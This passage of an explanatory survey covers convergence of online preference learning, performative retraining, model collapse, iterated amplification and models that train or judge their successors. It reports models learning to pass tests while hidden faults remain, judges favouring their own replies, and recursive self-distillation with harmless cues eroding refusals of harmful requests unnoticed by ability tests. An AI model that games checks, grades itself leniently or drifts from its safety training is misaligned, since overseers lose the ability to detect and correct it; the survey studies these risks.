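The regret proofs treat learning a reward and updating a policy as separate steps. Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, point out that the steps depend on each other, because the reward determines the policy and the policy writes the replies from which the next reward is learned. They combine both steps into one objective. Under the exact solution for a KL penalty, a policy's probabilities reveal the reward for which it would be optimal. Apart from a constant for each message, this implied reward is

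β × log(policy's probability of the reply/original probability)

SAIL draws pairs of replies from the current policy and records which reply in each pair people prefer. It then maximises the average of log σ(d), where d is the implied reward of the preferred reply minus that of the other, and σ(d) is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer that reply. Unlike ordinary methods, SAIL includes a term in the gradient for how the policy affects which pairs are drawn.

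Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, studied whether this procedure converges. They could not use the performance difference lemma, which compares two policies under the same reward. In SAIL, changing the policy changes the implied reward too, which adds the term

(new policy's average of the new reward minus the old reward)

If behaviour improves by 0.02 under the old reward but this term is −0.03, the score falls by 0.01. The lemma doesn't cover the extra term, so the monotone-improvement proofs that rely on it don't apply here.

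They instead examined the shape of the objective. If it is *strongly concave*, curving downwards in every direction, it has a single peak and gradient ascent can find it. Let B be the distance that the policy's parameters may move from their starting values. Their first theorem states that the original objective is strongly concave if βB is below about 0.174. Their second adds a reverse KL penalty,

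γ × KL(reference policy ‖ current policy)

and states that a large enough γ makes the objective strongly concave throughout any chosen bounded region.

The proof of the first theorem contains a sign error, which makes a term that bends the objective upwards count as bending it downwards. A small example contradicts the 0.174 threshold. Take one message with two equally likely replies, β = 0.1, and judges who prefer the first reply three times in four. If the first reply's share falls to 38 percent, the objective curves upwards, even though βB need only be 0.025 to include that policy. The second theorem survives with a larger penalty. With the sign corrected, the same steps require

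γ > 4 × (e^(2βB) + 2βB)

For βB = 0.5, the minimum γ rises from the published 4.4 to 14.9.

The convergence proof needs several further assumptions. The policy must be *log-linear*, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, as when only the last layer of a language model is trained. The *Fisher information* must have a lower bound, which means that every change in the weights noticeably affects behaviour, at every policy in the region. Gradient estimates must be unbiased, with limited noise, and people's preferences must stay fixed. Wu, Liu and colleagues also assume a tight limit on how fast the gradient changes with the weights, because the limit they can prove is too loose to give a useful rate. Under these assumptions, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the peak grows roughly as (1/ε) × log(1/ε).

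Reaching the peak is useful only if the policy there is good. Suppose the retailer's assistant starts with half honest replies and half false promises. Judges who can see the refund records prefer the honest reply three times in four, and β = 1.

| Objective | Share of honest replies at the peak |
|---|---|
| Reward with the usual KL penalty | 75% |
| SAIL | 70% |
| SAIL with reverse KL penalty, γ = 0.1 | 67% |
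| SAIL with reverse KL penalty, γ = 14.9 | 51% |

SAIL's objective peaks at a lower share of honest replies than the usual objective does, because a pair of identical replies scores no better than chance. Keeping some false promises raises the score by producing pairs with a predictable winner. The reverse KL penalty lowers the honest share further, since it becomes very large when the policy almost never gives a reply that the reference policy often gives. When the penalty is strong enough for the proof to hold, the assistant barely improves.

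The experiments used much weaker penalties. When Wu, Liu and colleagues trained only the last layer, as the theory assumes, they tried γ between 0.001 and 0.1. GPT-4 compared the models' replies with the preferred replies in a standard dataset. The best penalty raised an eight-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate from 5 to 13 percent. The smaller Phi-3's win rate rose from 16 to 23 percent, but its loss rate also rose, from 40 to 43 percent. The penalty seems to help, but the proof doesn't explain why it would at these strengths.

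The algorithm has one safeguard that doesn't depend on convergence. After every update, it moves the parameters back to within B of their starting values. For a log-linear policy, no reply can become more than e^(2B) times as likely as it was originally. With B = 0.5, a false promise that began with a 1 percent probability can't exceed 2.7 percent after any number of updates, even if the judges prefer false promises. As with the reference policy of a KL penalty, this limit holds only if engineers never recentre the allowed region on a later version.

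## Retraining when the deployed model changes its own data

In most proofs about online preference learning, the policy affects which replies people compare, but the people stay the same. Many deployed models also change how people behave, and therefore the data that the next version will learn from. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this effect *performative prediction* in 2020.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app after a concert. The app predicts that a country road will be the fastest way home, so many drivers take it and it jams. Suppose the journey takes 45 minutes minus half the predicted time, because a shorter prediction attracts more drivers. If the app predicts 10 minutes, the journey takes 40. After retraining on that evening's data, the app predicts 40 minutes at the next concert, few drivers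 take the road, and the journey takes 25. The next predictions are 25, 32.5 and 28.75 minutes, and they settle at 30, where the predicted and actual times match.

A *distribution map* gives, for each model, the distribution of the data that people produce once that model is in use. In *repeated retraining*, engineers find the model with the lowest average loss, or error, on the data produced under the last model, deploy it, and start again. A model is *performatively stable* if it is already the best one for the data produced under it, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data that would be produced under it. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, engineers can check stability by looking at one model and its data, but to check optimality they would have to know how people would react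 to every other model.

### When retraining settles

Whether retraining converges depends on three numbers. The sensitivity s is how far the data move for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The smoothness L is how much the gradient of the loss changes when a data point moves by one unit. The strong convexity m is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards in any direction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, state the basic theorem, which is that retraining converges to a single stable model if

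c = sL/m < 1

The proof shows that retraining is a contraction. Take two models, θ and θ′, and let G(θ) and G(θ′) be the models that retraining produces from their data. On θ's data, the gradient of the average loss is zero at G(θ), because that is the minimum. The loss curves upwards by at least m, so at G(θ′) the gradient has a size of at least m times the distance between G(θ) and G(θ′). But on θ′'s data, the gradient at G(θ′) is zero. Switching from one set of data to the other moves the data by at most s times the distance between θ and θ′, and so changes the gradient by at most L times that. Putting the two together gives

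distance(G(θ), G(θ′)) ≤ (sL/m) × distance(θ, θ′)

In the navigation example, s is 0.5 and L equals m, so the prediction's distance from 30 minutes halves every round. If drivers reacted three times as strongly, with a journey time of 75 minutes minus 1.5 times the prediction, 30 would still be the stable prediction, but retraining would move predictions away from it. Starting from 28 minutes, the next four predictions would be 33, 25.5, 36.75 and 19.9.

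Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges for a wider class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. If the navigation app learned from an equal mix of data from the last two concerts, the swings would die out even with the stronger reaction. After 28 and 33, its next predictions would be 29.25, 28.3, 31.8 and 29.9.

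The theorem does not cover neural networks, whose loss is not strongly convex. Ordinary convexity is not enough either, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note.

### Stable models that are bad

Convergence to a stable model is a guarantee about change, and it leaves open how good the model is. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most K, a stable model and an optimal one can differ by at most

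2Ks/m

On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss is higher than the stable model's by at least m/2 times the squared distance between them. Moving the optimal model to its own data can lower its loss by at most Ks times that distance. Since the optimal model's loss on its own data can't exceed the stable model's loss on its own data, the distance is at most 2Ks/m, and the stable model's extra loss is at most 2(Ks)²/m. This is a strong guarantee when people react only slightly to the model, but it may be too loose to be useful when they react more.

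Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining converges to the worst model available. To put a version of it in business terms, suppose a retailer sets a weekly advertising budget θ between 0 and 1, and its profit is zθ − θ²/2, where z is the strength of demand. For any fixed z, the best budget is z. But demand depends on advertising, with z = 0.75θ. At a budget of 1, demand is 0.75 and profit is 0.25. Its analysts calculate that, at that level of demand, cutting the budget to 0.75 would raise profit to 0.28. After the cut, demand falls and profit drops to 0.14. The next update lowers profit to 0.08, and further updates take it towards zero.

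Each of these updates is the best possible response to the latest data, and the contraction condition holds, with c = 0.75. Yet each deployed model is worse than the last, and the optimal choice was to leave the budget alone. Miller and colleagues show that this can happen whenever s lies between m/(2L) and m/L. The one-step guarantee of improvement on the current data holds in every round here, but it doesn't ensure that the deployed model improves, because the data change once the new model is deployed.

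A model's stability under retraining also doesn't show whether it is safe. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. The prediction then looks correct in the hospital's records, so a model retrained on them would make it again. By contrast, a model that predicts which patients will need to return to hospital can prompt care that prevents their return, which makes the model look inaccurate.

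### Policies that change their environment

A reinforcement learning policy can change both the rewards and what happens after each action. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) gives an example with one state and two actions. If the policy takes action A with probability θ, then A earns 0.5 − εθ and B earns 0.5 + εθ. Suppose A is recommending an unfamiliar product, B is recommending a bestseller, and ε is 0.2. Customers who sometimes see unfamiliar products enjoy the bestsellers more. The best policy recommends an unfamiliar product a quarter of the time and earns 0.525 on average.

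That policy is not stable. In the data it produces, bestsellers earn 0.55 and unfamiliar products 0.45, so retraining switches entirely to bestsellers. The extra enjoyment disappears and the average reward falls to 0.5. Both actions then earn the same, and the policy that always recommends bestsellers is stable. The performance difference lemma assumes fixed rewards, so applying it here would have predicted a gain.

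To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues add a penalty. They describe a policy by its *occupancy measure*, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state, and subtract λ/2 times the sum of the squares of these numbers. This favours policies that spread their visits widely and makes the solution change smoothly when the environment does. With S states, discount factor γ, and sensitivities e_r for the rewards and e_p for the transitions, retraining converges to a stable policy for the penalised objective if

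λ > 12·S^(3/2)·(2e_r + 5S·e_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

In the earlier grid of 25 squares and four moves, λ has to exceed 30,000 when γ = 0.9, e_r = 0.001 and the transitions don't react to the deployed policy. The penalty is then at least 15,000 for every policy, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 10 if no single reward exceeds 1. A policy trained this way would converge, but the task's rewards would have almost no effect on it.

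In practice, a much smaller λ may be enough. In the researchers' simulations, a learner steered a figure across a grid while other agents could override its moves. With λ set to 1, retraining failed to converge only when the other agents reacted too sharply to small changes in the learner's policy. When they reacted more mildly, retraining converged once λ was large enough, and larger values sped up convergence.

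### People who adjust gradually

Mandal and colleagues assume that the environment reacts to each policy immediately and fully. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets the environment depend on its previous state as well as on the policy. Suppose the retailer releases a more lenient refund assistant that will eventually raise the share of opportunists among claimants from 2 to 12 percent, and that each week the share rises by a tenth of the remaining difference. The share is 3 percent after one week and 5.4 percent after four, so an acceptance test on the first week's data would miss nine tenths of the eventual increase.

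Rank and colleagues compare three schedules. The first retrains in every round. The second, which Brown and colleagues had proposed for ordinary prediction, keeps each policy in place for several rounds and trains only on data from the last one, when people have had time to adjust. The third, a new method, also waits but uses data from all the rounds since the last update, with more from the recent ones. With a growth factor of 1.1, for instance, three successive rounds supply 30, 33 and 37 percent of the data.

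Waiting reduces the number of updates, and if the environment reacts only weakly to the policy, it also reduces the penalty needed for convergence. But waiting can take more rounds in total. The environment's reaction is 99 percent complete after about seven rounds if half the remaining gap closes each round, but this takes 44 rounds if only a tenth closes. In simulations with 20 trials per method, the mixed schedule settled fastest. However, Rank and colleagues measured settling by the distance from the average of the last ten policies in each run, which would also be small for a run that had settled on a bad policy.

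### Aiming for the optimal policy

All of these methods look for a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first algorithm that provably reaches an approximately optimal policy in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. The algorithm tries pairs of slightly different policies, each in the environment that policy brings about, rather than finding the best policy for the current environment. The difference in their results shows which direction of change is an improvement once people have reacted. In the advertising example, the algorithm would compare budgets of 0.99 and 0.97, each under the demand it creates, and move back towards 1.

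The proof requires a bonus for randomness in the policy that outweighs the environment's sensitivity. In the 25-square grid with γ = 0.9, suppose that only the rewards react to the policy, changing linearly by 0.001 per unit of policy change. If no reward exceeds 1, the weight on the bonus must be at least 1,250, even if the policy visits every square equally often. The bonus also keeps every action's probability above some minimum at the optimum, and the algorithm searches only policies that respect such a minimum. If one of the actions is paying an improper refund, the policy will therefore continue to pay some improper refunds.

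The number of trials needed grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.1 of the optimum takes 10,000 trials. A simulator can run that many, and in Chen and Huang's simulation the method found better policies than repeated retraining did. With real customers and a new policy every week, 10,000 trials would take about 190 years, and some of the policies tried would be bad.

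### Strong feedback and a stable signal

The basic theorem requires the model's influence on the data to be small, but on many platforms it isn't. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can still converge if part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model.

His example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and shows the ones with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. Let f be the current prediction and f* a *stable signal*, such as the video's quality. The average watch time is

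αf* + βf

where α is the strength of the stable signal and β the strength of the feedback. The engineers fit the next model by least squares, with a penalty of δ times the square of the prediction. For a video with average watch time y, the prediction that minimises the squared error plus the penalty is y/(1 + δ), so

f_next = (αf* + βf)/(1 + δ)

Each round multiplies the old prediction by β/(1 + δ), and retraining converges if this factor lies between −1 and 1. If α = 0.1 and β = 1.5, the model's influence is fifteen times as strong as the signal. Without a penalty (δ = 0), the factor is 1.5 and the predictions grow without limit. With δ = 1, the factor is 0.75 and the predictions converge to αf*/(1 + δ − β) = 0.2f*.

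The table follows two videos, a good one with f* = 1 and a mediocre one with f* = 0.5. The first model ranks them in the wrong order, predicting 0 for the good video and 1 for the mediocre one.

| Rounds | Good video, δ = 0 | Mediocre video, δ = 0 | Good video, δ = 1 | Mediocre video, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.55 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
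| 10 | 11 | 63 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 665 | 3,658 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Without the penalty, the platform's original mistake reinforces itself. With it, the good video overtakes the mediocre one in the ninth round. The penalty shrinks the stable signal and the model's own influence by the same factor, but the signal gains relative weight because it is added again every round, while anything left over from an old model keeps shrinking. After twenty rounds, the first model's predictions count for 0.3 percent of their original weight.

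This works only if α is above zero. If watch time depended only on the platform's own predictions, the penalised predictions would all shrink to zero, leaving no ranking to recover. The stable signal may also be undesirable. If viewers have a lasting weakness for misleading titles, the model does not influence that part of watch time, and retraining will converge to it just as reliably.

The penalty also makes the predictions too low. When the model predicts 0.2f*, people watch for 0.1f* + 1.5 × 0.2f* = 0.4f*, twice the predicted time. Hardt concludes that the penalty preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. This doesn't affect a platform that only needs to order videos, but a retailer that blocks refunds when a predicted fraud rate passes 10 percent would be using a distorted number.

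Even the ranking depends on the feedback being equally strong for every video. Suppose β is 0.5 for the good video and 1.5 for the mediocre one, perhaps because the platform promotes the mediocre one more heavily. With δ = 1, the predictions converge to 0.067 for the good video and 0.10 for the mediocre one, so the mediocre video permanently ranks higher. Retraining still converges to a limit that doesn't depend on the starting point, but that limit reflects promotion as well as quality.

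Engineers can sometimes separate the signal from the feedback using the record of past models. In the table's penalised case, the first three predictions for the mediocre video are 1, 0.775 and 0.606. The second change is 0.75 times the first, and multiplying 0.75 by 1 + δ gives β = 1.5. The update rule then gives the stable part, αf*. Hardt shows that this method works even if retraining has not converged or never will. It fails if the signal or the feedback changes between rounds, because the ratio of the changes in prediction then reflects those changes too.

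### Training on generated text

Language models face the same feedback when their own output ends up in the next training set. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that repeating this can lead to *model collapse*, in which the model loses part of the variety in the original data. Sampling alone can cause this loss. If a correct warning appears in one reply in a thousand and the next model is trained on a thousand replies, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them contains it. A model trained without the warning may not produce it, and then no later model will learn it from generated text.

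Hardt's analysis assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out sampling errors. A model trained only on its predecessor's output reproduces the predecessor exactly, including its mistakes. If a share 1 − λ of each training set is fresh, high-quality data, the model's difference from that data is multiplied by λ each round. With 10 percent fresh data (λ = 0.9), 12 percent of the original difference remains after 20 rounds and 0.5 percent after 50.

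Developers often keep all their old data instead of training only on the latest batch. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that this can prevent collapse, since a warning in the original data stays in the pool. But the old errors stay too. Suppose the first pool holds one unit of data and each round adds another unit, 10 percent of it fresh. By Hardt's formula, 77 percent of the original error remains after 20 rounds and 70 percent after 50. If the amount of generated text doubled every round while the amount of fresh data stayed the same, part of the error would never go away.

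Accumulation therefore suits a developer who wants to preserve a good first model, but a developer who wants to correct a fault in the first model would do better to discard the old output.

### When people's preferences move with the model

In these results, something outside the loop stays fixed, either the quality of a video or the fresh data. Human preferences could also be the fixed part. Assuming that people's preferences stay the same, Ferbach and colleagues showed in 2024 that if people keep choosing their favourites from a model's output and the next model trains on those choices, the process gradually optimises the model for their preferences.

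Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, drop this assumption. In each round of their setup, people see several outputs and tend to choose the one closest to their current preferences. The next model trains on the chosen outputs, possibly mixed with a fixed set of reference data. People's preferences then move part of the way towards the average of the new model's outputs.

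Suppose 10 percent of the refund assistant's replies are honest and 90 percent are reassuring but false. Customers mildly prefer honesty, scoring honest replies 0.6 and false ones 0.4. If they choose among many replies with moderate consistency, each round of retraining multiplies the odds of an honest reply by e^0.2, or about 1.22. If their preferences stay fixed, honest replies reach 45 percent after ten rounds and 98 percent after thirty.

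Now let customers' preferences move halfway towards the assistant's output in every round. After the first round, 12 percent of replies are honest, but customers have seen so many false ones that they now prefer those. After ten rounds, about one reply in ten thousand is honest. If preferences moved 1 percent of the way each round, honest replies would reach 36 percent after ten rounds and eventually dominate. The outcome depends on whether the assistant improves before customers come to prefer false replies.

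Satisfaction scores would not reveal the problem. In the fast-moving case, the average score of a reply rises from 0.42 to almost 1 when measured by customers' preferences at the time, but falls to 0.40 when measured by the preferences they started with.

Wei and colleagues prove that when all the training data are model-generated, every kind of output has its own equilibrium, in which the model produces only that output and people prefer it. If the model and its users start close enough to one of these equilibria, they converge to it. This requires the output to differ from the alternatives in some way that affects preferences. The earlier result that people's choices move the model towards what they want therefore no longer identifies a single outcome. For the same reason, the regret bounds for preference learning no longer have a fixed standard of comparison.

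Reference data can restore a single equilibrium. Let η be the share of training data that people choose from the model's output, and τ the consistency of their choices. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and the preferences together converge to one equilibrium, from any starting point, if

η × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ). With fixed preferences, the condition is only η × L_p < 1, so the second term is the price of letting preferences move. At τ = 1, the permitted share of generated data is 0.72 percent with fixed preferences and 0.28 percent with moving ones. In other words, more than 99.7 percent of the training data would have to come from the reference set.

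Their experiments used an image generator and ten kinds of picture, over 20 rounds. When all the data was generated and users started out preferring aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 to over 95 percent. When users preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90 percent of the data came from a balanced reference set, all ten kinds stayed close to equal shares under either preference.

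These runs lie far outside the proven range. At the researchers' setting of τ = 5, the theorem allows a share of generated data about a billion times smaller than the 10 percent they used, so the condition is much stricter than it needs to be. The runs also provide little evidence about moving preferences. In the main experiments, preferences moved by 1 percent a round, which leaves at least 82 percent of the weight on the original preference after 20 rounds. Users with a fixed taste for aeroplanes would probably have produced much the same result. However, Wei and colleagues also varied how fast preferences moved and found that one kind of picture still took over.

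The composition of the reference data can matter more than its amount. Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks above 8 percent each for users who preferred aeroplanes. When a balanced reference set made up half the data, all four ended below 8 percent. When a set designed for the purpose made up only a third of the data, they ended between 8.4 and 11.3 percent, at slightly higher cost.

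If training reproduces its data accurately, the update rule keeps each kind of output at or above 1 − η times its share of the reference data in every round, whatever people come to prefer. This holds whether or not training converges. Suppose half of the refund assistant's training data are reference replies, and 90 percent of those are honest. Then at least 45 percent of its replies will be honest in every round, and up to 55 percent could be false, provided nobody replaces the reference set with newer output.

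## Models that train or judge their successors

A model influences its successor more directly when developers use it to supply the training signal than when it changes the data that people produce. It can be a teacher, whose answers the successor learns to copy, or a judge, which scores the successor's replies. A fault in the model can then affect both the next version and the standard for evaluating it.

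### Iterated distillation and amplification

Christiano's *iterated distillation and amplification* is a proposal for using models to train their successors safely. Each round begins with *amplification*, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current model and combines the answers. The person and the copies together should do better than the person or the model could alone. In the second step, *distillation*, the developers train a new model to give the same answers directly. The person works with copies of this new model in the next round.

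A manager at the retailer might be deciding whether to relax the refund rules for damaged parcels. One copy of the current model summarises last year's claims, and another estimates how many people would exploit a looser rule. The next model learns to reach the manager's conclusion in a single step. If every question is split into two subquestions and the starting model gives no useful answers, the model after n rounds imitates a team of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds.

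The safety argument is an induction over training rounds. A model is *aligned* here if it tries to do what the person wants. Suppose the first model is aligned, a person working with aligned copies forms an aligned system, and a model trained to imitate such a system is aligned too. Then every later model is aligned, however capable it becomes. Each new model also has a more capable overseer, which consists of a person and many copies of the model's predecessor. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which this overseer also inspects the new model whenever training changes it, to check for faults that imitation might introduce.

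### How much error each round can add

Neither step will be perfect. Suppose distillation adds a probability p of a bad answer, and a single bad subanswer spoils the whole answer unless the person catches it. If each question has k subquestions and the person misses a share s of the bad subanswers, the model's error rate e(t) follows

e(t+1) ≤ k·s·e(t) + p

This is the earlier formula for errors that carry over, with c = ks. With two subquestions and a person who catches nothing, c is 2. If each round adds an error of 1 in 10,000, the total can reach 10 percent after ten rounds, and after fourteen the bound exceeds 100 percent. If the person catches three quarters of the bad subanswers, c is 0.5 and the error rate never exceeds 2 in 10,000. To keep c below 1, the person has to catch more than half of the bad subanswers when there are two subquestions, and more than nine tenths when there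 are ten. Catching them gets harder as the copies come to know more than the person.

In another version of the argument, a model is either aligned or misaligned. If each round has a 1 percent chance of making an aligned model misaligned, the chance of this happening within twenty rounds can be as high as 20 percent. The induction provides no guarantee about the successors of a misaligned model.

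*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used five artificial tasks to test whether this kind of training works. In one task, the model was given a rule for rearranging 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after up to 64 repetitions. Such a question is easy to split, since 64 repetitions are 32 followed by another 32. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

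The model started by answering at random, and the system it imitated changed throughout training. It still improved steadily, which is evidence that training can be stable even when the system being imitated keeps changing. But the experiment could not test whether alignment survives, because a hand-written program replaced the person and the tasks involved no conflict between what the person wanted and what the model might do. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment also does not show whether people can split real questions into subquestions in this way. They add that the training questions have to cover every subquestion that comes up, which the designers of a realistic system would have to arrange.

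### Objections to the two steps

A system can behave badly even if all its parts are well-intentioned. A thousand clerks who each carry out one step of a calculation can together run a program that none of them understands, and their good intentions don't affect what it does. Christiano agrees that this can happen, but replies that misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimisation, such as a search for whatever wins approval. The aim, he says, is to combine weak models in ways that add capability without adding misalignment. He thinks experiments should determine whether people can divide difficult thinking into small pieces like this.

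*Can corrigibility be learned safely?* objects that splitting a task into small pieces may leave out something important. Much of what people know about understanding others is hard to put into words, and they may be unable to apply it without seeing the whole task. Christiano accepts that some abilities would be lost and proposes continuing with an "impoverished overseer" that can answer only the most common queries. The objection is that this overseer may no longer know enough to keep the system open to correction.

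Distillation is also riskier if the new model is rewarded by the amplified system instead of imitating it, because the new model can then exploit that system's errors. Christiano and colleagues expect many applications to use reward-based training.

### The basin of attraction

Christiano argues that corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, has a broad *basin of attraction*, meaning that a roughly corrigible model will tend to become more so. Such a model may be wrong about what its overseer wants, but it can predict that the overseer would prefer a successor that understands better, so it helps to fix the error. A model with slightly wrong goals of its own would try to pass those goals on. If he is right, each round doesn't have to preserve alignment exactly, because corrigible models tend to correct small errors.

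Mathematically, the claim is that c is below 1 as long as the error is smaller than some radius R. A model stays in the basin if each round adds an error b of at most

(1 − c)R

With R = 0.1, each round can add at most 0.05 of new error if half of the old error carries over, but only 0.01 if 90 percent does. If 90 percent carries over and each round adds 0.02, a model that begins with no error can leave the basin in the seventh round. Outside the basin, the model may resist correction and its error can grow. One large jump in error can also take the model out of the basin, so a small average error isn't enough.

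The error here is in corrigibility, which training doesn't control directly. Developers can limit how far the parameters or the average behaviour move in each round, but a small change in either could still make a large difference to whether the model accepts correction.

Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, argues that repeated correction removes only the faults that people can detect. He compares developers to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake. The tests reveal leaks, but the builder needs a theory of waves and wear to know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm in ten years. Early tests of an AI system likewise don't cover its situation after it has run large research projects and redesigned parts of itself. Training against an observed fault can make matters worse, because the model may learn to pass the test while the cause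 remains, and the developers lose their evidence of the problem.

Suppose each round adds an error of 0.02, of which tests can detect 0.015. If corrections in each round remove half of the detectable error carried over from the previous round, the detectable part settles at 0.03. The undetected part grows by 0.005 a round and reaches 0.1 after twenty rounds. Engineers who measured only the detectable part would conclude that the system had stabilised.

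Gillen argues that a corrigible model may not be able to report its own faults in advance because, like the researchers, it can only guess how it will change in new conditions. When a reader of his essay asked why the model couldn't raise the alarm as it began to notice a problem, Gillen accepted that this could sometimes happen, but he expects many changes to be sudden. He also agrees that better monitoring and tools for examining a model's internal workings would help, though he thinks the benefit runs out quickly.

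Gillen concludes that this path to advanced AI is almost certain to fail. He bases this on imagining flaws that would pass every available test and judging how plausible they are, and he concedes that this method can overestimate the risk. Max Harms, who had proposed making corrigibility an AI system's only goal, has since come to share much of Gillen's concern. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Harms notes that essentially no experiments have tested his proposal. The closest evidence comes from models that developers train, for other reasons, to judge or teach themselves.

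### Models that score their own replies

Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced *self-rewarding language models* in 2024. The model writes several replies to each message and scores them against written criteria, and the developers train it to prefer the highest-scoring replies. The updated model writes and scores the replies in the next round. After two such rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from about 10 to 20 percent. A different model judged that comparison, so the gain did not come from the policy grading itself more generously. But the test measured helpfulness rather than safety, and two rounds are too few to reveal slow drift.

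*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simpler version, in which a reply's score is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it. The reference policy is also the current model. If the update fits these scores exactly,

π(t+1) ∝ π(t) × exp(log π(t)) = π(t)²

so each round squares the ratio between the probabilities of any two replies. Suppose the retailer's assistant has two possible replies to a complaint, and it gives the honest one 60 percent of the time and a false promise 40 percent of the time. The honest share rises to 69 percent after one round, 84 percent after two and 96 percent after three. If the starting shares are the other way round, the false promise reaches 96 percent just as fast. With a fixed outside score and a moving reference, each round would multiply the ratio by the same factor. Here the factor itself grows, because every update also makes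 the judge more certain. This kind of training improves a model whose most likely replies are usually right and entrenches the mistakes of one whose replies are not.

A model that scores replies in a separate step can still favour its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures this bias by comparing a judge's verdicts with trusted reference judgements, so a model that prefers its own reply because it is better does not count as biased. Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, gave their own replies a higher win rate than the reference judgements did, though QwQ-32B's bias was slight. Reasoning models were not reliably less biased than ordinary ones.

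This measures the bias at one point in time, and the bias could grow if developers retrain the judge. Gong and colleagues warn that retraining a judge on outputs it previously selected may reinforce its blind spots. Wolf and colleagues simulate a fixed judge, but a judge that shares its parameters with the policy changes with every update. A higher score may come from a better reply or from a more lenient judge, and developers need an outside evaluator to tell which.

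### Self-distillation with harmless cues

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that a model can lose its safety training by learning from itself. In *self-distillation*, the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher sees extra text, such as a hint or a user's comment, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing that text. Developers can use this to make a model behave as if a helpful instruction were always present. In *recursive* self-distillation, the updated student becomes the teacher for the next update.

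The researchers used two open models, Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B. The training set consisted of 20 harmful requests, all of which both models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was a short cue, either "I like Owls" or "Excellent". Before training, adding these cues to harmful requests did not make the models comply more often. A third cue, "Do not help with my request", served as a control.

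Each update used one request and one newly generated reply, so one pass through the training set took 20 rounds. In the *off-policy* version, the teacher wrote the reply after seeing the cue. In the *on-policy* version, the student wrote it without the cue. The researchers then tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 other unsafe requests, and a separate model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

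When the cue was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the replies, compliance rose from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4 and from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen3. The remark about owls raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89 percent. The effect was weaker in the on-policy version, where compliance was 47 to 57 percent with "Excellent" and 73 percent for Qwen3 with the owl cue. The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same. Scores on school mathematics and instruction following did not fall, so ordinary ability tests would not have detected the change.

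These figures describe the models near their worst, because the researchers chose the checkpoint of each model with the highest combined score for harmful behaviour on two sets of validation questions. For "Excellent" in the off-policy version, that checkpoint came after about 80 updates for Phi-4 and 120 for Qwen3. Longer training eventually made the models produce nonsense, and the researchers excluded checkpoints where more than 5 percent of replies were broken.

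### Why the moving teacher matters

Two control experiments show that repetition with a moving teacher caused the rise in compliance. Compliance fell slightly when Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained the starting models directly on the teacher's 20 original safe replies, and it did not rise when they ran self-distillation with the teacher frozen at the starting model.

The arithmetic resembles that of a moving reference policy. Suppose the odds that a reply opens by agreeing to help start at 1 to 10,000, and a cue multiplies them by 1.1. A student that copies a frozen teacher perfectly ends at 1.1 to 10,000, however long it trains. If the student becomes the teacher after every round, the cue multiplies the odds by 1.1 again each time, and after 100 rounds they are about 1.4 to 1.

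A constant factor can't be the full explanation, because at first the cues left compliance unchanged or lowered it. Their effect probably changed as the model did, and if so, testing the cue on the starting model could not have predicted the outcome. The researchers hypothesize that the cue slightly shifts the first few tokens of a reply and that repetition amplifies the shift. In support, they found that the trained model diverged from the original mainly in those tokens, where other research suggests that safety training has most of its effect. They leave a fuller explanation to future work.

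### Users, model size and ordinary prompts

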